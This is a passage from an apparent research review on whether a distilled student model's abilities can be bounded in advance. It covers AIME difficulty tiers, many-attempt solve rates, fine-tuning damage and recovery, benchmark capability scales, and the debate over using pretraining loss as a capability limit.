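The largest teacher in the dispute over the capacity gap was a 72B model from 2024, and QwQ-32B-Preview was an early attempt at a reasoning model. Both are far behind the models that someone would copy in late 2026. *Compress-Distill* used newer and larger teachers and included medicine, but its questions still have short answers that a program can check. The other experiments mostly use school mathematics, brief puzzles and common-sense questions, along with some programming exercises. None of these experiments requires a student to use tools over many steps, as in a network intrusion, or to help a person with laboratory work.

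Most of the reasoning studies also ran each configuration once, with a training recipe fixed in advance and a single attempt at each problem. This is a sensible way to compare students, but it doesn't estimate the most that a model of a given size can learn. Someone who wanted a capable 1.5B student would keep changing the teacher, the traces and the amount of training until one combination worked.

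## Experiments that separate easy problems from hard ones

When a student's score on AIME rises from 30% to 50%, it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or it may have begun to solve problems it never could. The difference matters for an upper bound because, if training only makes existing ability more reliable, a tester could find that ability in advance by giving the student many attempts before training. Telling the two apart requires results for individual problems, since the overall score is the same either way.

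### Four tiers of AIME problems

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 by how well six models did on them, with eight attempts per problem. The six were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two versions of it fine-tuned on roughly 1,000 reasoning traces, and three strong reasoning models, including R1.

| Tier | Problems | Rule |
|---|---|---|
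| Easy | 4 | The original Qwen model is right more than half the time |
| Medium | 10 | The lightly fine-tuned models are right more than half the time |
| Hard | 12 | All remaining problems |
| Extremely hard | 4 | Accuracy across the models is below 10% |

They then fine-tuned the same Qwen model on different numbers of R1's traces. The table gives accuracy in each tier, with R1 and two public models trained on far more traces for comparison.

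| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's 32B student) | 100.0 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
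| R1 (teacher) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 traces was enough for the student to master the medium tier. The topic hardly mattered, since 1,000 traces on algebra alone worked about as well as a mixture of topics. Short traces, or traces in the style of Google's Gemini, worked less well. The student seems to have needed to learn to reason at length more than it needed new mathematics. The small number of traces required follows partly from the definition of the medium tier, which consists of problems that lightly fine-tuned models can solve.

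Progress on the hard tier was slower. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as rising with the logarithm of the number of traces and levelling off at about 65%. The evidence for that ceiling is weak. Their student models stopped improving at around 50%, and the 65% figure comes from one public model, the highest point on the curve, rather than from a plateau. The tier also has only 12 problems, so each one changes accuracy by about eight percentage points.

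Students failed hard problems partly because the problems were long. When the researchers split a geometry problem into four sub-questions, one lightly trained student answered them correctly 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. Multiplying these gives 33%, close to the 37.5% it scored on the whole problem, as expected if errors compound across steps. Another problem was hard almost entirely because of one heavy calculation, the volume of a tetrahedron. Training on the 1,000 problems most similar to the hard tier raised scores by only about five points, a smaller gain than from doubling the number of traces.

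The extremely hard problems needed an unusual approach. In one, each corner of an octagon is red or blue at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The short solution groups cases by the number of blue corners. With three or fewer, a suitable rotation always exists, and with five or more it never does, so only the case of four needs detailed counting. R1 instead grouped the cases by angle of rotation and couldn't account for the overlaps between them. Advice to choose the approach with the least calculation did not help, but an explicit instruction to divide the cases by blue corners did. As with prefix recovery, the model could finish once somebody supplied the missing step. A model that could run Python code reached 25% on this tier, so the zero scores do not limit what a user with tools or a good hint could achieve.

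They also don't show that distillation fails differently on the hardest problems. On the hard tier, DeepSeek's 32B student trails R1 by 1.27 in log-odds, which is less than its gap on the medium tier. If it trailed by the same 1.27 on the top tier, where R1's success rate is 9.4%, its own rate would be 2.8%, and it would fail all 32 of its attempts about 40% of the time.

These results date from early 2025, and small models have improved since. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong et al., 2026) reports a score of 62.5% on AIME 2026 for Polaris-7B, which was trained from DeepSeek's 7B student with further reinforcement learning. That average doesn't show whether the model can solve problems like the four hardest.

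### Damage that short answers do not show

The student trained on 100 traces did worse than the original model even on easy problems. Experiments from 2026 on off-model fine-tuning (training a model on text that a different model wrote) suggest why.

The researchers fine-tuned several students on various teachers' answers to everyday chat requests. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as formatting rules; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects; MATH-500; and a set of olympiad problems. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some scored much lower on the two mathematics tests. The drop was larger at the harder levels of MATH, although a fixed drop in log-odds would also lower scores by more points there, because scores on the easier levels start close to 100%.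 Removing the few mathematical questions from the chat data made no difference.

Weak teachers only partly explain the decline, because Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both much stronger models. The researchers tentatively conclude that a student picks up the teacher's style of written reasoning and then reasons badly in that unfamiliar style. On MMLU, the student answers each question with a single token, so there is little reasoning to disrupt.

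Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, found a similar split between tests when they trained Qwen3-8B on corrected solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in score after training with two existing methods of learning from corrections.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | +4.7 | −1.8 | −19.5 |
| SODA | +6.4 | −5.2 | −11.9 |

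These are single training runs, but the losses on MATH-500 are far larger than the sampling error. Someone who tested the SPOT student on only MMLU and GSM8K would have concluded that it was as able as before.

In another experiment, Deshmukh and colleagues varied how much of a student's wrong answer the correction rewrote. All the corrections were right and differed only in how far they departed from the student's own writing. Accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems fell from about 95.5% before training to 91.6% after training on the smallest possible edits, 80.7% after the largest rewrites, and 74.4% after the dataset's own reference solutions. This fits the explanation that training on an unfamiliar style lowers accuracy.

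The damage is easy to reverse, which is the more troubling result for a tester trying to set an upper bound. In the off-model experiments, a small amount of training on the student's own answers to unrelated chat requests, written before its fine-tuning, usually restored most of the lost performance. Starting the student's solution with a little text from its original version also helped. Allowing 64 attempts per olympiad problem narrowed the gap between one damaged student and its original version but did not close it. So a student that fails hard problems shortly after distillation may still be able to solve them after training on a small dataset.

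### Hard problems as training material

A student that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning, because there is no success to reward. Projected distillation is meant for this case. A stronger model makes the smallest edit that corrects a wrong attempt, and the student learns to prefer the new wording where the text changed. As the student improves, the stronger model corrects the student's latest attempts.

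Deshmukh and colleagues called a problem hard if Qwen3-8B failed it in all 16 attempts. Of 11,998 MATH problems, 628 were hard. They trained the student on 501 of these and kept the other 127 for testing, along with 2,885 hard problems from four other collections.

| Training | 127 MATH problems: one try | 16 tries | 2,885 other problems: one try | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 15.0% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
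| Reinforcement learning | 2.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| SODA | 3.1% | 29.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| Projected distillation | 5.6% | 35.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

Training on one set of hard problems therefore helped with others, but it helped less when the problems were less similar. The odds of a correct answer on a single try rose about 4.5-fold on the MATH problems and 1.8-fold on the rest. Nearly all of the gain outside MATH came from two collections, Omni-MATH and DAPO-Math. On 199 older AIME problems, the single-try score did not detectably change (1.6% before training and 1.3% after). Training on 501 hard Omni-MATH problems instead raised the 16-try score on the held-out MATH problems to 36.2%, about the same as training on MATH.

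The comparison used one training run per method and reported each method's results from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, which inflates all the figures. "Hard" here means hard for the student, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off and its answers limited to 3,072 tokens. With reasoning on, the same model scores 97.4% on MATH-500. Since the hard set was about 5% of MATH, the student could probably have solved at least half of it by reasoning for longer. Even without reasoning, the untrained student solved 15% of the held-out problems when given 16 more tries at each, after failing all of them 16 times.

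The experiment has no comparison group trained on easy problems, so it doesn't show that the difficulty of the training problems helped. Li and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly for on-policy distillation. They gave each teacher four tries at every problem in a large collection and formed three training sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher always solved, those it never solved, and a random sample. The resulting students had almost the same average score across six mathematics tests. Training only on grade-school problems from GSM8K produced more than 80% of the usual gain.

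Sorting problems by the student's success gave much the same result. The table shows DeepSeek's 1.5B student after distillation from Polaris-7B.

| Training problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 | OlymMATH-Hard | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.5 | 30.1 | 4.7 | 41.4 |
| Only those the student never solved | 90.1 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 41.4 |
| Only those it always solved | 89.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 41.4 |
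| All except those it always solved | 89.8 | 31.1 | 5.4 | 42.0 |

Problems the teacher would get wrong can still be useful for training the student. The teacher only has to score whether each of the student's next words is sensible, and it can do that without reaching the right answer.

This result is compatible with the four tiers, where difficulty decided nearly everything, because the tiers describe the test problems, while Li and colleagues varied the training problems. The two studies mostly agree about the effect of training problems, since Sun and colleagues also found that their topic mattered little and that close resemblance to the test added only a few points. Both results suggest that students mainly learn a way of reasoning. The students in the table were also reasoning models before this training, and whichever problems they trained on, they solved about 90% of MATH-500 and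 5% of the olympiad problems in OlymMATH-Hard.

The result may not carry over to training on traces, where developers usually discard problems that the teacher fails. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty by how low a probability the student assigns to the text of a worked solution. This measure helped predict which datasets would work for weak students such as Gemma-2B, but it was not a consistent guide across students, and a reward model's rating of the solutions' quality was a better guide. Li and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to models that use tools or act as agents.

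In Li and colleagues' experiments, the relationship between teacher and student mattered more than the difficulty of the training problems. A 14B teacher built on a different base model produced a much weaker student than Polaris-7B did, even though the 14B model scored higher. When the teacher was descended from the same model as the student, training on mathematics alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming too. With such a teacher, leaving dangerous or difficult problems out of the training set would do little to keep the student from learning the corresponding skills.

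### New ability or greater reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counts a problem as solvable if any attempt succeeds. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original never solves in any realistic number of attempts.

A model can become more accurate on a single try while solving fewer problems over many tries. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three questions. One model answers them correctly with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another has a probability of 0.5 on each. On a single try, the first model averages 60% accuracy and the second 50%. Over 256 tries per question, the second is virtually certain to solve all three, while the first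 has only a 54% chance of solving the third.

Reinforcement learning seemed to produce the first kind of model. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on mathematics, programming and visual problems when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the original 32B model scored about nine points higher than the trained one at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the solutions to problems that a model rarely got right. Among the hardest GSM8K problems, the original model solved 25 and produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them.

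DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, by contrast, scored well above the model it started from at every number of attempts. This comparison covers only one student, which learned from 800,000 samples, while the model trained by reinforcement learning had no outside source of solutions.

Kim and colleagues tried to find out what those samples had added. They trained a 1.5B base model on a stronger model's solutions, using only problems the base model could already solve, and compared this student with DeepSeek's student of the same size. Their student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 tries, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 tries.

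The results by difficulty were similar. Of 18 problems that the base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, Kim and colleagues' own student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's never solved two. They conclude that distillation extends what a model can do only when it brings new knowledge. However, they didn't measure knowledge, and the AIME gap is four problems. DeepSeek's student also had many times more training data, which could explain the difference.

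#### On-policy distillation

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that distillation did not enable a student model to solve any test problems it couldn't already solve. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student with either of two teachers and tested it on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. With the better teacher, single-try accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But the original student, given up to 1,024 tries, could solve every problem that either distilled student solved in 256. After checking the solutions by hand, the researchers found that the original had solved 73 of the 90 problems and the distilled versions 65 and 63.

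This procedure was biased towards finding nothing new, because only the original student got extra attempts. The teachers were also unusual. Other developers had made both 1.5B models by applying reinforcement learning to the same student, so the teachers may have had little to teach it beyond reliability.

Distillation from a stronger teacher can increase the number of problems a student is able to solve. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. On AIME 2026, the 4B student solved 12 of 30 problems at least once in 48 tries before distillation and 21 afterward. Across all the tests, it stated an answer about as often as before, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain. For the two smaller students, the number of problems solved at least once fell slightly on average. Their single-try scores on AIME 2026 were at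 most a tenth of the teacher's, but on GSM8K all three students came close to the teacher when given many tries.

Some of the small students' apparent weakness came from failing to stop. After distillation, they often reasoned until they hit the 30,720-token limit without stating a final answer, even though the correct value had frequently appeared early in the text. A grader that looks only for a final answer would fail these attempts, but a person reading them might find what they needed.

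*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used synthetic tasks to separate facts from skills, and its title states the result. This is plausible because the teacher only grades what the student writes, so it can't reward a fact the student never mentions. Training on traces shows the student the fact directly. The paper also cites the Qwen3 report as evidence that on-policy distillation can expand the range of problems a student can solve, but on AIME 2025 the gain was a single problem.

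#### Challenges to the contrast with reinforcement learning

Later work has weakened the claim that reinforcement learning can't add ability. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-capable model to navigate mazes. On mazes with two turns, the original model failed even with up to 512 attempts, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrowing of the range of problems a model can solve to continued training on problems it already solves. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries let it solve more problems within 256 attempts than the original did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also raised single-try and 256-try scores, by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond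 the model's limit. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reconciles some of the conflicting results by arguing that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it.

So the choice between distillation and reinforcement learning matters less than which problems the model practises on, how long it practises, and whether an outside source gives it solutions it would not have found itself.

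A tester could try to bound what distillation will make reliable by sampling the undistilled student many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. In *Solving Without Stopping*, this limit held in all 27 combinations of training method, student size and test, in that no distilled student's single-try score exceeded the share of problems it had solved at least once before distillation. That is a lenient standard, because it compares one attempt after distillation with 32 or 48 before. It also doesn't cover distilled students that get many attempts, and on that measure the 4B student went from solving 12 problems to 21. Even if a student fails a problem in all 256 tries, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate on that problem is below about 1.2%. DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved AIME problems that its base model had missed in all 512 tries.

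## Whether scores on one test predict scores on another

Counting the problems a student model solves over many attempts measures its ability only on those problems. A tester who wants to rule out that a model can help with a cyberattack often has only its mathematics and programming scores, and has to predict from those. Statistical studies of many models show that such predictions are often roughly right, but few of the studies check this separately for distilled models.

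### A common scale from overlapping tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, began this line of work. An ordinary scaling law requires somebody to train many models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used the scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities explained much of the variation. With a single ability, their account comes down to two formulas:

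ability = θ · ln(training compute) + ν

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β · ability + γ)))

The constants θ and ν depend on the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, while β and γ depend on the test. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. Two models with the same ability should get the same score on any given test, whichever family they come from.

If that is right, distillation poses no special problem for forecasting. A distilled student would count as an unusually efficient model, because its training compute excludes what went into the teacher, but its scores on some tests would still predict its scores on others. Ruan and colleagues also report using simpler tests, which involve no tools or actions, to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 act as agents. Safety testers want to make similar predictions. But the study dates from May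 2024, months before reasoning models and the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 were released.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dropped training compute from the model and kept only the scores. Their formula is the Rasch model with a slope, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

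Models that took different tests can be placed on one scale if other models took both. Suppose models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one. A and C have no test in common, but we can compare them by using B's two scores to estimate how much harder the second test is. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They chose the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 known scores, which covered fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Because only differences in capability matter, they fixed the zero point and the unit by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

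On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and Denain did this work, has a rescaled version called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which it updates as new scores appear.

### How large the errors are

In ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the data from the other nine, the scale explained 86% of the variation in scores. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. This typical error is more useful to a tester than the 86%, because any sensible scale will explain most of the variation among models that differ as widely as these, which range from weak 2023 models to GPT-5.

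These are also fairly easy forecasts. The method can fill in a missing score only if the model has scores on other tests and other models have scores on that test. It can't predict performance on a dangerous task that nobody has yet given to a model.

Ho and colleagues ran a harder check against METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. They fitted a line from their combined capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, R² was negative, so its forecasts were worse than guessing the average every time. This is surprising because time horizons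 also come from software tasks. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a test similar to the target isn't necessarily a good proxy for it, and that using several tests together is safer than relying on one.

The fitted line also implies that a small difference in capability can mean a large difference in time horizon. OpenAI's o3-mini is 0.22 units below o3, which is about five months of progress at the frontier. The formula predicts that its time horizon would be less than half as long as o3's.

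The scale has two weaknesses as an upper bound that can't be seen in the average error. The first is that the shape of the curve is uncertain at the extremes, where a tester needs it. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did as well as the S-shaped curve in cross-validation. But the two give different predictions for weak models. With a slope of 1, the S-curve predicts a score of 4.7% for a model 3 units below a benchmark's difficulty, while a straight line with the same slope at its midpoint predicts zero for any model more than 2 units below. The existing scores are not enough to tell which is right.

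Ho and colleagues also think that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near zero on them and such scores provide little information about difficulty. An overestimate would make forecasts for a new model too low. For example, if a tester forecast a score of 1% on a dangerous task, and the task was one log-odds unit easier than estimated, the true figure would be 2.7%.

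### Models that do not fit the scale

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when estimating how quickly developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing power, because a student benefits from its teacher's compute as well as its own. As a check, they put the distilled models back, which added the Qwen2.5 family, and the estimated yearly reduction in compute went from about sixfold to fivefold. This shows that distilled models don't much change the relationship between compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether a student's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others.

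It is also hard to tell which models to remove, because developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a frontier model, from GPT-4.5.

The choice of models matters more. The researchers preferred widely cited models and avoided any heavily optimised for one benchmark, because their capability scores would be unrepresentative. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a student distilled for a single purpose is the kind of model they avoided, so an error of 10 points among general-purpose models may be a poor guide to the error for that student.

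DeepSeek's students, described earlier, don't fully fit a single scale of ability, on which a more capable model would score higher on every test. The distilled 8B Llama model was 1.9 log-odds better than the ordinary instruction-tuned version on MATH-500 but 1.3 log-odds worse at calling software tools. Qwen3-4B beat DeepSeek's 32B student in competition mathematics but lost to it on regional knowledge. However, the gaps between R1 and its students in mathematics, science and programming were close to what a single drop in ability would produce. These students' scores therefore mostly follow the trend across reasoning tests, but not on tests of knowledge and tool use.

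General-purpose models also depart from the scale, but by less. Claude models did better than forecast on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests identifying where photographs were taken, Claude models did worse than forecast and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in nearly the same data. Burnham named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

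Forecasts of the trend fail when training methods change. A straight line drawn through the best models up to September 2024 would have underestimated the best models of the following year, all of which were reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress has been 90% faster since April 2024. A tester who used the old trend to predict when a dangerous ability would arrive would have predicted too late a date.

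### General ability and knowledge of hazards

The best-known evidence connecting general ability with dangerous knowledge comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measured something else. The study combined each model's scores on standard tests into one measure of general capability, then correlated that measure with scores on safety benchmarks across dozens of models. One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models with more general capability reliably scored higher on WMDP.

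This makes sense, because hazardous knowledge is mostly ordinary biology, chemistry and computing, so a model can learn it without being taught it deliberately. Ho and colleagues make a similar assumption about cybersecurity in their more recent scale, which includes Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, alongside tests of mathematics and common sense.

Even a strong correlation between two tests can leave prediction errors large enough to weaken an upper bound. If general capability and hazard test scores had a correlation of 0.9 across models, the typical error in predicting a hazard score would still be 44% of the standard deviation of those scores, because √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would be 6 or 7 points, and some models would have larger errors.

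The correlation also reflects how developers trained the models in the sample. They mostly used broad collections of text, so models that knew more biology tended to know more of everything. Distillation could weaken this link. A student trained on a biology specialist's answers could know more biology than its general score suggests, while one trained mainly on mathematics traces may know much less.

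### Rating what each question demands

If one number can't describe a distilled student, a profile might. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, replaced the single difficulty of a question with 18 ratings, covering such things as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads each question and rates it on every scale, following a written rubric that runs from 0 (no demand) upward.
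2. The researchers compare the ratings with a model's results, and find the level of each demand at which it starts to fail.
3. They train a simple classifier to predict from a new question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

The ratings describe the question and don't depend on which models failed it, which avoids the circularity of defining difficulty by failure rates. They also allow forecasts for a task that no model has attempted, which Ho and colleagues' scale can't provide.

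The study's 15 models included four of DeepSeek's distilled students, from 1.5B to 32B parameters. As in the released scores, reasoning training had improved the students' reasoning, while their knowledge depended more on size. A profile can show that a student reasons well but knows little, whereas a single scale averages the two.

A tester could in principle rate the demands of a dangerous task without running it, and compare them with the student's profile. If the task required a level of knowledge at which the student nearly always failed, and nothing else could compensate, the comparison would support an upper bound on the student's ability to do it. But the profile only describes the student as tested, without documents, search or further training. The questions are also mostly short, and their 18 ratings don't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes over hundreds of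 steps.

### What failing easy questions shows

All these methods assume some shared order of difficulty. So does the simplest upper bound, which requires every model to do at least as well on the easy test as on the dangerous task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that would challenge this assumption because people find them easy and leading models get them wrong.

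The researchers wrote simple questions about pictures, word order, counting and everyday logic, and kept only those that at least one of five models failed in four tries. Then they wrote variants of each, for instance by changing names or colours. Four people attempted every original question, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them answered correctly. After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained, 544 in total. Each model answered every question six times.

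They calculated several scores from these answers. Each model tried each of the four questions in a family four times, giving 16 answers per family. In the table, "any of 16" means that at least one of those answers was right, and "all 16" means that every one was.

| Model | One try | Any of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
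| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low effort | 39.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The last row matters most for upper bounds, because a tester who required consistency would have given a zero on an easy test to a model that could solve something in 92% of the families. Consistency matters to someone who wants to leave a model working unattended, but an attacker who can check the results and try again needs only one success.

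Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. This slightly overstates the models' ability, because "any of 16" counts a family as solved if the model answers just one of its four questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9% with four tries at the same question, hardly better than with one, so it failed about 2% of the questions nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from questions that a model never answered correctly.

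Still, when one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually did so on only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question barely predicted failing its variants. A single failed question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, and a tester needs many versions of the question to show that it does.

#### Whether difficulty has one order

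Different kinds of question were hard for people and for models. People were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

Much of this may be due to how the questions were chosen. In arithmetic and word puzzles, where the models were strong, a question that a model got wrong was probably tricky enough that some people got it wrong too. In vision, a plain picture of overlapping keys could be enough to make a model fail. An ordinary sample of questions gives a different result. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, for which 189 people in the US and the UK helped to establish the difficulty of questions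 that language models then answered. The researchers who built it found in 2024 that models failed more often on questions people considered harder, but they found no level of difficulty low enough for the models to make no mistakes.

Models agree with each other about which questions are hard more than they agree with people. In families where at least three of the 18 models made mistakes, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed a random question. But two small models can have opposite strengths. When credit required all 16 answers to be right, GPT-6 Luna scored 30% on mathematics and rule-following and 52% on reasoning and language, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 47% and 17%. The second category has only 18 families, so the figures are rough, but the two models differ in which category is harder. The exam includes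 small, fast models from three developers, with no indication of which are distilled.

#### The inference from easy to hard

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low instead of high effort, its strictest score fell by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 in vision. Weak vision is therefore a more convincing limit than weak arithmetic, because a user can't overcome it by letting the model think for longer. But it limits fewer dangerous tasks, because finding a flaw in a program, for example, doesn't require vision, though guiding a novice from photographs of a laboratory bench might.

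The smallest models also accounted for 111 of 132 failures to carry out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these 132 failures, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one. Like a format error, this kind of mistake lowers the score but doesn't limit what a person could learn from reading the model's working.

These results show that a model that fails some easy questions, or answers them inconsistently, may still be very capable. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures with a Gemini model's gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest. However, none of the 52 combinations of model and reasoning effort they tested failed nearly all the questions. The lowest single-try score was 37.9%, from a small model with its reasoning switched off, on questions chosen to make models fail. So the exam has no example of a model that fails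 nearly all easy questions and succeeds at hard ones. If a student model solved none of 60 varied items in the relevant subject, that would still be evidence about its present ability. The greater risk in relying on that evidence is that a little further training can remove the failure, as the fine-tuning experiments showed.

### Text prediction as a single yardstick

Any index built from benchmarks needs new ones as models saturate the old ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that needs no test questions in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of what language models can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss that the distillation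 scaling law uses.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. With the proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, found that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when it reaches around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

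*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. It would therefore make a very good easy test, since it is harmless, cheap to run and related to many other abilities.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which leaves the pretraining loss unchanged.

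Kaplan supported this by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which follows Ho and colleagues' method. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports the figures for four OpenAI models. The last column adds the capabilities Ho and colleagues had estimated a year earlier.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
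| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss stayed the same. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, by a margin equal to more than a year of progress at the 2022 to 2025 pace, but scored 12 points lower on the index. Similarly, the index rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

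The two indexes agree closely. Rescaling Ho and colleagues' index to match Anthropic's for GPT-4o and o3 gives 142.2 for o1 and 136.5 for GPT-4.5, each within half a point of Anthropic's score. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch with loss, although the two indexes probably share many benchmarks.

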